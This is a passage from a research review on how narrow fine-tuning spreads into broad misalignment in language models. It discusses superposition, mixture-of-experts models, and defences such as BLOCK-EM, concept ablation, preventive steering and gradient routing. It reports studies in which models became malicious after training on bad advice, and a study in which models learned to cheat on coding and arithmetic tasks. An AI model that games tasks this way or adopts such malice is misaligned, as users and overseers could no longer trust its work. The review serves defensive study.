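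All of these measurements assume that features are directions. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trained a single steering vector that produced four different behaviors when added at four different strengths. In another experiment, two vectors each steered a model toward a different task, but their sum steered it toward an unrelated one. Hewitt optimized the vectors to do this, so the results show what is possible in a language model rather than what fine-tuning usually does. Still, they mean that the side effects of shifting a model's activations may depend on the size of the shift in ways that cosine similarity would not predict.

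### How spillover would follow meaning

If neurons develop as Cammarata describes, training that strengthens one of them will mostly affect concepts related to the one it mainly represents. Fine-tuning tends to reuse what neurons already do, as Shone and Dunlap found in models with emergent misalignment. A hypothetical neuron for deceiving users might also have come to represent planting security holes and giving bad advice. Training on insecure code could strengthen that neuron, and all three behaviors with it. Spillover of this kind would be consistently harmful, as emergent misalignment is.

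According to the weight-update formula, clean neurons would remove chance overlap on the reading side of a feedforward layer's output matrix but not on the writing side. This matrix turns neuron activations into the layer's output, so its reading factor for two inputs is the overlap between their neuron activations. Because neurons are separate coordinates, only neurons active on both inputs contribute to that overlap. If each neuron represents one feature, both inputs must contain the features of those neurons. The matrix writes its output into the crowded stream, where faint chance overlaps between features remain.

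Recursive generalization also changes what to expect from a wider network. If a narrow network has one neuron for all bad advice and a wider one has separate neurons for medical and financial advice, spillover between the two topics should shrink as the network grows, even if chance overlap did not cause the spillover. Less spillover in wider networks would therefore confirm the superposition account only if the spillover that disappears is between unrelated behaviors.

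A chain of related steps can also produce a pairing that looks arbitrary, as "iy" and "do it yourself" show. Researchers could distinguish such a chain from a chance mixture by finding the neurons that change most when a model learns insecure code and tracing them back through pretraining checkpoints. If a neuron's responses to code and to malice developed one from the other, or both from an earlier response, they are related in meaning, even if the relation is hard to see in the fully trained neuron.

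## Architectures and training methods that reduce superposition

If incidental overlap between features causes spillover, a network with less superposition should have less spillover. Several architectures and training methods reduce superposition or aim to reduce it. They change the network itself, whereas AEGIS limits drift during fine-tuning, whatever its cause. Most studies of these approaches measure overlap, accuracy or interpretability, and few test whether fine-tuning the resulting network affects fewer unrelated behaviors.

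A network can have less superposition either because it has more room for its features or because it represents fewer of them. The second is easy to achieve. Elhage and colleagues note that penalizing the total size of the activations removes superposition from their toy networks, which stop representing the least important features. They expect this to hurt language models' performance a lot, because these models represent many things that come up less than once in a million tokens. However, a small reduction in superposition should barely raise the loss if training has settled on the amount that minimizes it, since the loss is nearly flat around its minimum.

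### Mixture-of-experts networks

A dense network computes all its neurons for every token, including those that matter only for German text or Harry Potter. Superposition lets the network use these otherwise idle neurons to represent other features. A mixture-of-experts network instead skips most of them, because its router sends each token to only a few experts. Giving separate features separate neurons then adds little computation, so Elhage and colleagues predicted in 2022 that these networks should have less superposition. In their survey, Shi and colleagues found no direct empirical test of this prediction.

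*Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts* (Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson, 2025) examined superposition in toy networks that compress 100 sparse features into 20 dimensions and then recover them. The dense network used all 20 dimensions together, while the mixture-of-experts networks divided them among four, ten or twenty experts. The more experts a network had, the fewer features it represented per dimension. The dense network had the most superposition but also the lowest loss, by about 0.03 to 0.08, though the gap narrowed as the number of experts grew.

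Part of the trend may come from how superposition is measured. The measure takes a weighted average of the experts' features per dimension, with weights that add up to 1, and then divides it by the number of experts active at once. If the formula is read literally, this division halves the ten-expert network's score and cuts the twenty-expert network's to a fifth, regardless of how their features are arranged. The division does not affect the four-expert network, which uses one expert at a time, and that network still had less superposition than the dense network.

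The mixtures also represented fewer features, roughly one per dimension. In a smaller test with 20 features and six dimensions, the dense network represented ten features and the mixture represented eight. Some of the reduction in superposition therefore comes from representing fewer features rather than separating them better.

The toy experts also each have their own space, so features in different experts cannot interfere, whereas all the experts in a transformer language model share one residual stream, so the vectors they write can still overlap.

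Routing can also limit spillover without changing superposition at all. Suppose that each expert is a single matrix, that expert $e$ contributes to the output with weight $p_e(x)$, and that the routing itself stays fixed. One training step on input $x$ then changes the output on input $x'$ by

$$-\eta\,\Big(\sum_e p_e(x)\,p_e(x')\Big)\,\big(h(x)\cdot h(x')\big)\,g.$$

This is the earlier weight-update formula with an extra factor for how far the two inputs use the same experts. In a network that sends each token to 8 of 128 experts with equal weight, this factor is on average 1/16 as large for two tokens with unrelated routing as for two with identical routing. Routing alone can therefore reduce spillover, so less spillover in a mixture of experts would not show that superposition had caused the spillover in the dense network. The attention layers have no experts, so this reduction does not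 apply to them.

### Forgetting and misalignment in mixtures of experts

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Head Attention as a Source of Catastrophic Forgetting in MoE Transformers*, compared forgetting with and without routing. They took two dense Qwen3 models, attached LoRA adapters, and trained the adapters on eight tasks in a row. The adapters served as the experts. The average change in score on earlier tasks, in percentage points, was:

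| Adapters | Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| One adapter for all inputs | −19.0 | −7.3 |
| Adapters constrained to perpendicular directions | −8.1 | −5.4 |
| Routed experts | −11.2 | −5.5 |
| Experts routed separately for each attention head | −4.5 | −5.1 |

Ordinary routing reduced forgetting in both models, but perpendicular adapters without a router did slightly better. With a single adapter, the wider 8-billion-parameter dense model forgot less than half as much as the smaller, narrower one. Extra room for features might explain that, but the larger model is also deeper and more capable.

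Chen, Huang and colleagues attribute the remaining forgetting to attention, which mixes the outputs of its separate heads into one vector before the router reads it. The router then sends inputs with quite different combinations of properties to the same expert. The experts with the most varied inputs forgot the most. Even with the same number of possible routes and parameters, routing each head separately cut the loss from 9.3 points to 4.5.

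Their measurements fit superposition poorly, because the directions that encode the four properties they tracked (subject area, stance, word frequency and position in the text) overlapped little. The old and new tasks seem to have interfered because they used the same weights. Shared weights don't fully explain the interference, though, because training gradients for different combinations were almost perpendicular. To a first approximation, a step along one gradient doesn't change the loss for inputs whose gradient is perpendicular to it. The damage must come from steps too large for that approximation to hold, or from the small overlap between the gradients.

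Full-scale mixtures of experts forget too. In *Dynamic Expert Specialization* (2025), full fine-tuning on six tasks together lowered one such model's average on seven general benchmarks from 62.4 to 55.5, and its instruction-following score from 42.5 to 30.8. In *Group then Scale* (2025), a mixture whose experts specialize in groups of languages forgot less than a dense model. Learning four new languages raised the dense model's perplexity (a measure of how badly it predicts text) on languages it already knew by 2.0, and the mixture's by 0.7. But the mixture also used a different fine-tuning method, so the experts may not account for the whole difference.

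Mixture-of-experts architectures do not prevent emergent misalignment. Schreiber and Goldstein found it consistently in only two open models, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, and both are mixtures of experts. The two Qwen models in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* are as well. Schreiber and Goldstein cite work by Rim and colleagues in which small mixtures were less vulnerable than dense models to safety losses from harmless fine-tuning, and conclude that size matters more than architecture.

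Their comparison can't separate the two, because they tested no dense open model as large as these. Size is also ambiguous. They counted all of a mixture's parameters, but Qwen3-235B uses only about 22 billion of its parameters on each token, fewer than the dense Llama-3.1-70B, which showed the effect in just one of its two runs. Qwen3-235B's residual stream is 4,096 numbers wide, half the width of Llama's. If the larger Qwen model stores more features in that narrower stream, crowding could contribute to its misalignment. But it may also simply be better at inferring what kind of person would write insecure code.

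### Splitting neurons

Another way to reduce superposition is to divide the same number of connections among more neurons. In *Expand Neurons, Not Parameters*, Kong, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) partly trained a small network, replaced each neuron with several sub-neurons that each read a different part of the original neuron's input, and then continued training. They removed the smallest weights to keep the total number of nonzero weights the same.

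The main test used true-or-false inputs in groups of four. The network had to answer "yes" if all four inputs in any group were true. With eight groups and eight neurons, the original network was right 78.7% of the time. Splitting each neuron in two raised accuracy to 99.4% when each group's inputs stayed together, and to 88.7% when the split was random.

Kong and colleagues explain that even a random split helps because two groups collide only if all eight of their inputs land on the same sub-neuron. Splitting every neuron in two makes collisions about 128 times rarer. But a random split can also separate inputs that belong together. All four inputs in a group land on the same half of a given neuron only about 10% of the time, so with eight neurons, roughly 40% of groups have no sub-neuron that receives all their inputs. This probably accounts for much of the difference between 88.7% and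 99.4%.

In image classification, Kong and colleagues had to guess which inputs belonged together, and random splits did about as well as informed ones. The gains were largest in the narrowest networks. Measured overlap also fell, partly because sub-neurons that share no inputs always have perpendicular weights. A control with the same number of sub-neurons and nonzero weights, but without separate inputs, generally did worse. This suggests that reducing collisions helps accuracy, at least in these small networks. Kong and colleagues did not test spillover or transformers.

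One could easily adapt the true-or-false task by retraining the network to answer "no" for a single group and counting for how many other groups its answer changes.

*DUNE* (2026) splits neurons in a trained network, replacing a neuron that responds to several concepts with one unit per concept. The method is designed to leave the network's behavior unchanged. If a neuron responds to both legal text and recipes, a clean split means that training on legal text can change the legal unit without changing the recipe unit. Fine-tuning both the original network and the split version would be a useful experiment, because they would start with the same skills.

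### Weight-sparse transformers

In a weight-sparse transformer, almost every weight is zero. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained such models on Python code at OpenAI. After every training step, they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero, until only about one weight in 1,000 remained in the sparsest models. A neuron with so few connections cannot easily read a feature spread over many dimensions, which creates pressure during training to represent each feature in few dimensions.

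Researchers tested sparse models on 20 simple choices, such as whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. The smallest circuit that could make these choices was about 16 times smaller than the one in a dense model with the same pretraining loss. Widening the sparse model while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed improved both its predictions and its interpretability.

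Smaller circuits suggest that different tasks interfere less, but the circuits can still share components. The four main components of the quotation-mark circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and this task uses only nine of them. Changing one of those components could affect whatever the other 32 connections are used for. Gao and colleagues also found that some concepts, especially in harder tasks, remain spread over neurons that have other functions, though much less than in dense models.

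Fine-tuning could undo the separation. A LoRA adapter normally changes every entry of a weight matrix, so it would reconnect parts of the network that pretraining had kept apart. Full fine-tuning can also make zero weights nonzero. A fair test of spillover would have to hold those weights at zero during fine-tuning.

Weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability. Gao and colleagues had trouble scaling them beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights and doubt that they will ever match the most capable models, but the sparse models are still useful for research. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights can be explained individually, far more than in dense models. It uses one sparse and one dense model, both trained on simple stories. Fine-tuning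 both on the same narrow behavior would directly test whether superposition explains broad generalization, though models this small could show only simple kinds of spillover.

### SoLU and adversarial training

SoLU, short for softmax linear unit, is an activation function that favors features confined to single neurons. It replaces each activation $x_i$ with

$$x_i\,\frac{e^{x_i}}{\sum_j e^{x_j}}.$$

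The SoLU activation function multiplies each neuron's input by its softmax over the layer, which weakens features that are spread over several neurons. In a layer of eight neurons, a feature that activates one neuron at 4 and leaves the rest at 0 comes out at about 3.5. A feature with the same overall size (Euclidean norm), spread over four neurons at 2 each, comes out at only about 0.44 on each, or 0.88 overall. This discourages spreading features out, but two unrelated features could still use the same neuron, so it doesn't guarantee less superposition.

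Hollard, Mohimont and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Superposition and Interference in State-of-the-Art Low-Parameter Vision Models*, added SoLU to small image classifiers. Accuracy fell by nearly 50% in two MobileNet designs and hardly changed in a ConvNeXt design. They conclude that the MobileNets had depended on interference. In one of the MobileNets, however, SoLU made the internal feature maps more similar to one another. SoLU may simply have removed information that the network needed. Hollard and colleagues also normalized SoLU's output, which scales weak signals back up, partly offsetting the penalty for spreading them out.

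Adversarial training, which teaches a network to resist deliberately altered inputs, lowers superposition in toy networks. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (Elimadi, 2026) attributes this to the network dropping features. Elimadi trained networks to compress 100 features, 30 strong and 70 weak, into 20 dimensions. Adversarial training dropped exactly the 70 weak features at every level of sparsity tested, while ordinary training kept all 100 at the two highest levels.

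The experiment almost guarantees this result. The weak features never exceed 0.2, while the attacks, set at a tenth of the average input size, are about 1 or larger. An attack can completely swamp a weak feature, so the network loses little by ignoring it. In trained image classifiers, the result seems to depend on the task. Shi and colleagues report that as robustness increased, the estimated number of features rose when the task was simple and the network had capacity to spare, and fell when the task was complex or capacity was short.

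Even where adversarial training reduces superposition, fine-tuning may benefit little if the reduction comes from losing features. Fine-tuning can't disturb a feature that the network no longer has, but the network has also lost whatever that feature did. A language model would probably lose features for rare facts and skills.

### Slower learning without superposition

Superposition may also speed up training. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Superposition unifies power-law training dynamics*, trained a student network to copy a teacher that scales each of 1,024 features by a fixed amount. The $i$-th most common feature appeared with a frequency proportional to $i^{-a}$, and the teacher scaled it by $i^{-b}$. For a student with a dimension for every feature, they derived that the loss falls with training time $t$ roughly as

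$$t^{-\alpha}, \qquad \alpha = \frac{a+2b-1}{a}.$$

With $a = 1.1$ and $b = 0$, the exponent is about 0.09. Students with fewer dimensions than features had an exponent close to 1 for most values of $a$ and $b$. Halving the loss takes about 2,000 times as much training at an exponent of 0.09, compared with twice as much at an exponent of 1. Without superposition, the student learned common features first and rare ones much later, whereas with superposition every training step affected many features at once and the student learned them in parallel. The overlap that could cause spillover in fine-tuning would therefore be useful in pretraining.

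However, the advantage depends on the data. When $b$ is 0.5, the formula already gives an exponent of 1 without superposition. Besides having fewer dimensions, the compressed students had a ReLU and a learned bias, which the other students lacked. Chen, Chen and colleagues say the exponent of 1 appears only with these additions. Compressed students were faster only in the middle of training, and their width limited the final loss. Shi and colleagues note that nobody has established a comparable speed-up in language models.

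### Why shared features would still cause spillover

None of these designs should prevent spillover between two behaviors that use the same feature. Suppose each behavior has a direction of length 1, with a component of 0.4 along a shared feature, and the remaining parts have a chance cosine similarity of 0.016. The cosine similarity of the two directions is then

$$0.4 \times 0.4 + (1-0.4^2)\times 0.016 \approx 0.173.$$

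Removing the incidental overlap lowers this to 0.16, a reduction of about 8%. The shared feature still carries nearly all of the spillover.

Some designs could even strengthen that route. Weight-sparse training discourages a network from using more neurons for a concept than it needs. A feature for malicious characters might then depend on a single neuron involved in every malicious behavior, so a small change to that neuron would affect all those behaviors.

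### A decisive experiment

A decisive experiment has to change the overlap between features without changing the features. Comparing existing models can't do this, because larger or sparser models also differ in what they have learned. Researchers could instead add invented behaviors to the pretraining text, such as an unusual spelling habit or a made-up unit of measurement, and control how these relate to one another. Some pairs would be unrelated and appear in separate documents. Others would often appear in the same documents but also occur alone. A third group of habits would always belong to one invented character.

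The researchers would then pretrain several copies of a model on this text. A penalty would keep the directions for chosen pairs perpendicular in some copies and push them to a cosine of 0.1 or 0.3 in others. Stevinson and colleagues used a similar control when they forced one class's direction to be perpendicular to the rest. The width, text and number of features would stay the same, so a difference in spillover could be traced to the overlap. Since a model might represent a habit in more than one direction, the researchers would also have to check that the penalty hadn't just moved the overlap elsewhere.

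Next, they would fine-tune each copy on one behavior from each pair and measure the other. Each copy should train until the trained behavior has changed by the same amount, rather than for the same number of steps, because a larger change causes more spillover. Full fine-tuning would avoid the extra overlap that a LoRA adapter can create. A test that stopped early could miss emergent misalignment. In Schreiber and Goldstein's runs, the models had learned 93% of the coding task on average before the misalignment appeared.

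If incidental overlap causes spillover, the two members of each unrelated pair should affect each other in the copies with forced overlap but not in the perpendicular copies. The same should hold for pairs from the same documents if the model represents the two members separately. If a single feature for the invented character controls its habits, those habits should affect one another in every copy.

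Comparing models of different widths would show how much chance overlap between features matters, without having to force the features apart. The comparison should use the average squared spillover between unrelated behaviors, after subtracting the variation between repeated runs, because positive and negative overlaps would cancel in a plain average. If feature directions are random, this measure should be proportional to $1/m$, where $m$ is the width, so quadrupling the width should cut it to a quarter.

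The last step would be to fine-tune the same models on harmful data. Bad medical or financial advice would work better than insecure code, since it causes emergent misalignment in much smaller models. If the wider models had less spillover between the invented unrelated behaviors but became just as malicious as the narrower ones, incidental overlap would explain the spillover but not emergent misalignment. If spillover and malice both fell, the researchers could keep the width fixed, force the directions for bad advice and malice apart, and see whether misalignment fell again.

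## Blocking or constraining features during fine-tuning

Researchers can also test the role of features without pretraining new models, by fine-tuning an ordinary network while preventing training from changing chosen features. If one of those features causes the spillover, the model should still learn the narrow skill, but without the spillover. Methods that block features have to identify them first, whereas AEGIS, which limits changes to token scores, and TReFT, which protects the tokens of the chat template, don't require knowing which features matter.

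### How BLOCK-EM finds and blocks latents

Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, blocked a small set of SAE latents in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Their SAE has about 131,000 latents and reads layer 20 of the model's 32 layers. To choose the latents, they adapted OpenAI's method for finding persona latents in GPT-4o, comparing the original model with a copy fine-tuned on incorrect financial advice:

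1. They ran both models on OpenAI's 44 test prompts and kept the 250 latents that rose most and the 250 that fell most.
2. They steered both models along each of these latents at a fixed strength. Steering the original model in the direction of the change should make it misaligned, and steering the fine-tuned model the opposite way should repair it. About 80 latents at most went on to the next step.
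3. For each remaining latent, they found the strongest steering that left no more than 10% of answers incoherent. They discarded latents that could not both cause and repair misalignment, and kept the 20 that repaired it best.

They then fine-tuned the original model again with an added penalty. Let $z_k$ be the activation of latent $k$ in the model being trained and $z_k^0$ its activation in the original model on the same token. If $K^+$ contains the latents that rose in the misaligned copy and $K^-$ those that fell, the penalty is the average over the tokens of the training answers of

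$$\sum_{k \in K^+} \max(0,\, z_k - z_k^0)^2 + \sum_{k \in K^-} \max(0,\, z_k^0 - z_k)^2.$$

The penalty is one-sided. If a latent in $K^+$ has an activation of 0.5 in the original model, raising it to 0.8 adds a penalty of 0.09, but lowering it to 0.2 adds none. A constant $\lambda$ weights the penalty relative to the ordinary training loss.

### Results across domains

Without the penalty, training on bad financial advice made 40% of answers to held-out test prompts misaligned. The rate fell to 21% with $\lambda$ at 1,000 and to 2.8% at 100,000, though at that strength 12% of answers were incoherent. Layers after the 20th can adapt to the penalty, so Ustaomeroglu and Qu also froze them. Misalignment then fell from 38% to 3% with almost no added incoherence.

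Ustaomeroglu and Qu reused the same 20 latents while fine-tuning on six other domains, including health advice, legal advice and vulnerable code. With $\lambda$ at 13,000, misalignment fell by an average of 93%. Incoherent answers became 2.7 percentage points more common, and the models gave the intended bad advice about 4% less often.

Blocking 20 random latents had no effect on misalignment, and blocking the 20 that had changed most reduced it only partly. Many of the latents that fine-tuning changes most therefore seem to contribute little to misalignment. Blocking also worked less well when the researchers shuffled which latents were kept from rising and which from falling. It worked much better once they blocked about 13 latents, but blocking only the three latents added between 10 and 13 did little. Misalignment seems to depend on a group of latents, as with the ten persona latents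 in GPT-4o.

For the same reduction in misalignment, a KL penalty usually weakened the narrow skill more than BLOCK-EM did, probably because it also limits the changes that the task requires. In *Inoculation Adapters*, Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026) argue that tests like this one favor methods that limit all generalization, since the only behavior worth keeping is narrow. The KL penalty did worse despite that advantage. But the test doesn't show whether BLOCK-EM would let a useful trait, such as answering in French, spread beyond the training topic.

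### What a successful block implies

Blocking a malice feature can remove misalignment regardless of why training strengthened that feature. Let $v$ be the direction that training on bad advice strengthens and $m$ the direction of a malice feature, both of length 1, with cosine similarity $c$. If a penalty holds the reading of $m$ fixed, training can still push along

$$v - c\,m.$$

This push leaves the malice reading unchanged and raises the bad-advice reading by $1-c^2$ instead of 1. With a chance overlap of 0.016, the narrow skill loses about 0.03% of its gain. With an overlap of 0.4, it loses 16%, which a larger push could make up for. The block prevents the model from learning the skill only if the two directions are identical. BLOCK-EM causes only a small loss of narrow skill, so bad advice and malice are unlikely to be entirely the same feature, but they could share part of a feature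 or overlap incidentally.

The more informative result is that blocking twenty latents chosen from the finance model also stopped nearly all the misalignment caused by other data. This supports a shared feature or a shared group of features. If chance overlap caused the misalignment, each topic should affect a different mix of malice-related latents, and the finance latents would miss much of the misalignment from other topics.

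Separate but related features that lie close together could also produce the same result. In addition, the search favors latents that strongly control malicious answers. If all malicious answers depend on these latents, blocking them would work regardless of what initially caused the malice.

### Why misalignment returns

The protection fades with longer training. With $\lambda$ at 3,000, about 32% of answers were misaligned after two passes through the financial data. The penalty stayed close to zero throughout, so the blocked latents did not rise on the training answers. They could still have risen on the test prompts, where the penalty never applied, and measuring them there would be a simple check.

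Ustaomeroglu and Qu considered three other routes, one of which is that fine-tuning might have changed what the latents mean, so that blocking them no longer blocked the same features. They consider this unlikely because the SAE still reconstructed the activations well. Good reconstruction is weak evidence, since SAEs with nearly random directions can also score well on common tests.

Misalignment also returned when the researchers froze every layer after the 20th, so its return doesn't require later layers to learn to produce it without the blocked latents. Another test showed that the later layers cannot produce the misalignment alone. The researchers took a model in which misalignment had returned and replaced its layer-20 activations with those of the original model at every token it generated. Misalignment fell to 0%, with no incoherent answers and 2% refusals, even though the later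 layers kept their fine-tuned weights.

The remaining explanation, which Ustaomeroglu and Qu consider the best, is that other directions at layer 20 carry the misalignment signal. Replacing the whole activation vector shows that the signal passes through that layer but not which direction carries it, so they repeated their search on the model in which misalignment had returned. They found new latents that could cause and repair misalignment, with about 60% of the effect of the original 20 on average. Blocking 100 latents drawn from both searches consistently lowered misalignment during long training.

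Several explanations fit a return through other latents:

- **Overlap:** continued training makes the total push larger, so more of it reaches malice-related features that nobody blocked.
- **Redundancy:** the model has several features that can each support malicious answers, and training strengthens another when one is unavailable.
- **An incomplete list:** the SAE split one feature into many latents, and the researchers blocked only some of them. A latent also has a threshold, so its direction can strengthen somewhat before the penalty applies.

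Measuring the new latents in an unblocked model trained for just as long could separate some of these explanations. The latents should rise more in the blocked model if training uses them as substitutes for the blocked ones, and about equally in both models if they rise only because the total push from training grows.

A KL penalty has a similar weakness. *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (2025) cites work by Soligo and colleagues in which misalignment spread again after very little training without the penalty.

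### Concept ablation fine-tuning

BLOCK-EM lets the model keep using a feature at its original strength. Concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT), which Helena Casademunt and colleagues introduced in 2025, removes the unwanted concept from the activations throughout training. For a concept with a single direction $u$ of length 1, it replaces the activation vector $h$ with

$$h - (h \cdot u)\,u.$$

The gradients lose the same component, so the model has to learn the task without the concept. After training, the component is no longer removed from the activations. In the simple linear picture, this blocks a shared feature and an accidental overlap equally well, because neither can produce a push along $u$.

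Riché and colleagues compared CAFT with other methods in nine set-ups. Each dataset taught a wanted and an unwanted trait together, and both could spread to other topics. In one set-up, the model learned to give dangerous advice in French about extreme sports. A good method would keep the model writing in French and prevent the misalignment.

On average, CAFT offered a worse trade-off than preventive steering or inoculation prompting, which asks for the bad behavior during training and drops the request afterward. The KL penalty did worst. This ranking is tentative because the confidence intervals were wide and the results varied greatly between set-ups. Still, CAFT's weaker result is what one would expect if several directions carry a trait and the researchers remove only some of them.

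### Preventive steering with persona vectors

In 2025, Runjin Chen and colleagues proposed preventive steering, which does the opposite of ablation by adding a direction for the unwanted trait during fine-tuning and removing it afterward. They called this direction a persona vector and calculated it as the difference between a model's average activations on answers with the trait and on answers with its opposite. The usual explanation is that the vector already supplies the trait, so training changes the weights less to produce it.

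In *Shifting the Gradient*, Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026) tested adding the persona vector while fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They trained the model directly on malicious answers, so their results concern how it learns a trait shown in its training data, not how narrow training generalizes broadly. A language model scored the trained model's answers for "evil" from 0 to 100. Adding the vector lowered the score from 91.7 to 33.3, and from 34.3 to 1.3 when the training data were milder. A random vector of the same length barely lowered the score, so the effect depends on the vector's direction.

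The vector also interfered with learning a harmless trait. When Grant and colleagues rewrote the malicious answers in capital letters, the model's output was 99.4% uppercase after ordinary training and 50.8% uppercase after training with the vector. Stronger steering almost eliminated the malice but stopped the model from learning to write in capitals. One possible reason is that the two traits overlap. Another is that the model learned to use capitals only when the vector was present.

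The method worked less well for some traits. The hallucination score fell only from 99.3 to 86.0, and in Qwen3-4B it hardly changed. Vectors for one trait also protected against others unevenly. At a high strength, the "evil" vector lowered sycophancy from 94.1 to 59.2, but the sycophancy vector lowered "evil" only from 91.7 to 81.4. The overlap between two vectors is symmetric, so overlap alone cannot explain this difference.

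#### A push in the opposite direction

Grant and colleagues found that the usual explanation, that the persona vector accounts for the malice in the training answers, is incomplete. At the strength they used, the vector made those answers harder to predict. Training without the vector pushed the model's activations toward "evil". The vector added more malice than fitting the data required, so training with it pushed them away from "evil". After the researchers removed the vector, the model's activations were further from "evil" than the original model's.

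They then controlled this part of the gradient directly, without adding a vector to the activations. The "evil" scores after one pass through the data were:

| Gradient along the "evil" direction | Malicious training data | Ordinary training data |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 90.0 | 0.0 |
| Forced to weaken the trait | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| Forced to strengthen the trait | 96.1 | 97.7 |
| Removed | 89.6 | 0.0 |

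The last row is the closest to a feature block. Removing the gradient along the "evil" direction, in every layer and at every token, barely slowed the learning of malice. Training must have used other directions, or reached this one indirectly through later layers. The success of preventive steering therefore doesn't show that the trait depends on one direction, because the method trains the model against the trait as well as removing the push toward it. Forcing the gradient to strengthen the trait on malicious data also lowered the coherence score from 89.4 to 31.0.

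Riché and colleagues replaced the vector with a LoRA adapter trained to show the unwanted trait. They kept this adapter fixed while training a second one on the task, then discarded the first. This suppressed the unwanted trait more than preventive steering did, but in its simplest form it also kept less of the wanted trait. A random adapter of the same size gave no protection. An adapter for an unrelated trait weakened both the wanted and the unwanted trait, so part of the effect may come from training the model in a state that is absent once the adapter is removed.

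### Gradient routing

An earlier approach gives a skill its own part of the network. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) lets chosen training examples update only chosen weights or activations, while each prediction still uses the whole network. Researchers can then delete the part that learned an unwanted skill.

In one experiment, a small network learned to compress images of handwritten digits into 32 numbers, with the digits 0 to 4 routed to one half of the numbers and 5 to 9 to the other. A separate decoder that received only the second half could reconstruct 5 to 9 but produced nearly the same image for all the digits from 0 to 4. Ordinary training does not separate the digits this way. Both sets consist of similar strokes, so a code learned from one also works well for the other.

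Routing can also gather unlabeled material that is related in meaning to what was labeled. Cloud and colleagues pretrained a language model with 303 million parameters and routed the token "California" to a single dimension of the residual stream. Apart from variants of "California" itself, the output vectors closest to that dimension belonged to tokens such as "Oregon", "Colorado", "Texas" and "Sacramento". Cloud and colleagues call this effect absorption. Once a region has useful features for a topic, related examples rely on those features, and training on them is less likely to create new ones elsewhere.

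In a larger model, they routed 20 virology terms to a small set of neurons. After they deleted those neurons and briefly retrained the model on data that included two virology texts, its loss was still 0.182 higher on virology but only 0.032 higher on general text. The difference remained when they excluded the 20 terms from the measurement. The method is sensitive to its settings. In a smaller experiment on children's stories, routing more data made the model worse at the stories it was supposed to keep.

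Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, applied gradient routing to fine-tuning. They added two sets of neurons to a frozen model and let examples of detected cheating update only one set, which they later deleted. With both sets in place, Qwen3-8B learned to cheat on up to 38% of arithmetic problems. After the deletion, it almost never cheated. When they trained a control without routing and deleted the same set, it still cheated on about 22% of problems.

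Ward and colleagues also fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on coding tasks in which half of the examples involved cheating, but labeled only a fifth of the cheating examples. After the neurons were deleted, the model did not cheat on any of 99 test tasks, even when the prompt told it to. A model trained without routing cheated on about 80%. This suggests that the deleted neurons had also absorbed much of the unlabeled cheating, but the result comes from one training run per method, and Ward and colleagues describe their evidence for absorption as weak.

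Deleting neurons removes both the narrow skill and any behavior that spreads from it, so these experiments can't show how the two are connected. To investigate the connection, researchers could train only added neurons on insecure code and test the model before deleting them. If the model still became malicious, the cause could not be a change to existing neurons involved in both coding and malicious behavior. It would have to be what the new neurons write into the residual stream, which could still involve either a shared feature or overlapping directions.
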